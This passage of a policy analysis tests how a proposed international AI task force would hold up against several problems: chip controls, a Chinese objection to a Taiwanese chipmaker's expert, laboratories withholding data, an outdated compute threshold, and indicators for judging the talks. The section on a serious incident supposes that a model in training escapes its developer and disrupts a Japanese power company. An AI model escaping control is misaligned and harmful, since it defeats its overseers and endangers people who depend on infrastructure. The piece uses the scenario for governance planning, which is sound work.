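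Delegates would probably complain in their opening statements and then get on with the work. Trump did not mention AI chips in his opening remarks at Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting left them out. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. New American controls halfway through the year would be a harder test. Beijing threatened countermeasures in November, and keeping its delegation at home would be an easy one to carry out.

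The exclusion also creates a practical problem, because a test site needs chips and monitoring devices, and the task force could not discuss the American licences that some of these may need. An exception for the task force's own trial equipment would solve this, but using chips already at the site would be simpler.

### China objects to an expert from a Taiwanese chipmaker

If the chair invited an engineer who knows how a manufacturer could mark chips so that monitors can identify them, China could not reject the engineer on its own. A rejection needs six of the ten members and must be based on competence or a conflict of interest. But outvoting China would achieve little, because the group can't do without it.

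Beijing would probably look for a condition it could accept. For the APEC summit, it insisted on the one-China principle, APEC's memorandum and established practice (Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026)). A new task force would have neither a memorandum nor established practice, so whatever its chair agreed to for the first Taiwanese expert would become the practice. Both Beijing and Taipei would therefore take the case more seriously than one engineer's attendance seems to justify.

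The chair would then look for a discreet alternative, such as a written paper or an employee from one of the company's foreign factories. Taipei might see this as a downgrade. Its APEC envoy, Stan Shih, called Taiwan an indispensable partner in the AI industry before he flew to Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*).

Approving all twelve experts together at the first meeting, before a dispute arose over any one name, would help. The list would describe each seat by skill, and name plates would show each expert's name and field but not their employer or country. China could still object to an expert, but it would have to reopen a package that included the experts it preferred.

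### A leading laboratory refuses to supply data

Nobody in the task force could compel the laboratory, and the laboratory's own government might be unable to either. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that no US federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord that American technology companies signed in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to notifying regulators, and sets no deadlines for reporting. The main American testing centre examines models under voluntary agreements. Its budget is 15 million dollars a year, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart.

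China's government has more power over its companies, but Delo describes supervision there as scattered among several agencies. Many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models.

The trial could still go ahead if a laboratory refused to cooperate, because the host supplies the site and the jobs. A refusal would do more harm to the practice notices, since only the developer knows exactly how much computation a run used. The laboratory would probably send only published material and cite trade secrets, which would give its competitors a reason to hold back too.

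A useful amendment would require the final report to list what the task force requested from each company and what the company provided. The secretariat could also combine figures from at least three companies before members saw them. For a stronger remedy, members would have to pass reporting laws at home or make cooperation a condition of government contracts.

### The threshold is out of date by month six

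If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP at the start needs about 5.8×10^25 six months later. At the highest estimate, 16 times a year, it needs 2.5×10^25. Velasco and colleagues mention computation only as a possible membership criterion, with a question mark beside it, and ask for periodic reviews without saying how to revise a numerical threshold.

The draft lets members lower the threshold in month six, but only by consensus. A government whose developers had just trained several models slightly below the threshold would have a reason to object. The old threshold would probably stay, and the task force would miss some of the runs that its members most wanted to know about. This would do limited damage, because the threshold here only decides which runs require a notice. The same delay in a treaty that limited training could allow a dangerous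 model to be trained.

Members could add a rule that each government also gives notice of its three largest runs, whatever their size. This rule wouldn't go out of date as training becomes more efficient. But it would produce some trivial notices from countries with small developers, and it would show rivals how far apart they are, which the leader may not want to reveal.

### A serious incident happens midway

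If a model in training escaped from an American developer in month seven and disrupted a power company in Japan, the task force would have no emergency role under the draft. If the company were Chinese, a warning could go through the planned US–China channel, but Japan has no part in that channel.

Ministers and security services would take over at once, and the developer's lawyers would limit what it said. The task force might lose a month or two while officials dealt with the emergency. Some members would then demand talks on stopping dangerous runs, which its terms exclude, and the American delegation might receive orders to say nothing. But leaders would also pay more attention to the task force, which had seemed obscure a week earlier, and its draft form for incident notices would become useful.

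Two additions would help members use that attention. In month three, they could rehearse their response to an invented incident so that each government learned whom to call. After a real incident, the government concerned would have 60 days to report when the developer noticed the problem, when the government learned of it, and when it told other members. Those times would show where the information was delayed, while causes and blame would be left to other bodies.

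### Judging the talks after a year

An outsider could count most of what matters from published dates and figures. The levels in the table are suggestions, like the terms themselves.

| Sign | Good result after twelve months | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs declared | At least one practice notice each from the United States and China | Notices only from governments with small developers |
| Trials completed | Results from two sites and at least 88 jobs, with error rates | A site agreed, but no figures |
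| Notices exchanged | A notice within 72 hours for most incidents that later become public | Press reports of incidents, but no notices |
| Formal replies received | All ten governments answer the interim report within 90 days | Several "take note" of it or say nothing |
| Company data | Most requests answered with unpublished figures | Brochures and published reports |

The number of notices is hard to interpret on its own, because zero could mean that there were no incidents or that the reporting system failed. An outsider should compare it with the incidents that companies, victims and journalists have disclosed. Formal replies can also mislead, because a government that rejects a recommendation and explains why has taken the process more seriously than one that welcomes the whole report and changes nothing.

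Several developments would suggest that the talks had become a substitute for action:

- Members extend the deadline although they have no new data and no new question.
- A test site slips twice, while the number of meetings and joint statements rises.
- The main achievement is a promise that one government describes on television and no published text contains.
- Delegates spend more time on seats and scope than on trial results.
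- A government cites the talks as its reason for delaying rules at home.

Delay at home is the most serious of these, because national reporting laws would supply much of the information the task force needs. According to Delo, a bill on reporting AI incidents has already stalled in the US Congress. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and said this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA. Lawmakers can reject her proposal on its merits, but if they told her to wait for a technical report due in 2028, the task force would be doing harm however well its trials went.
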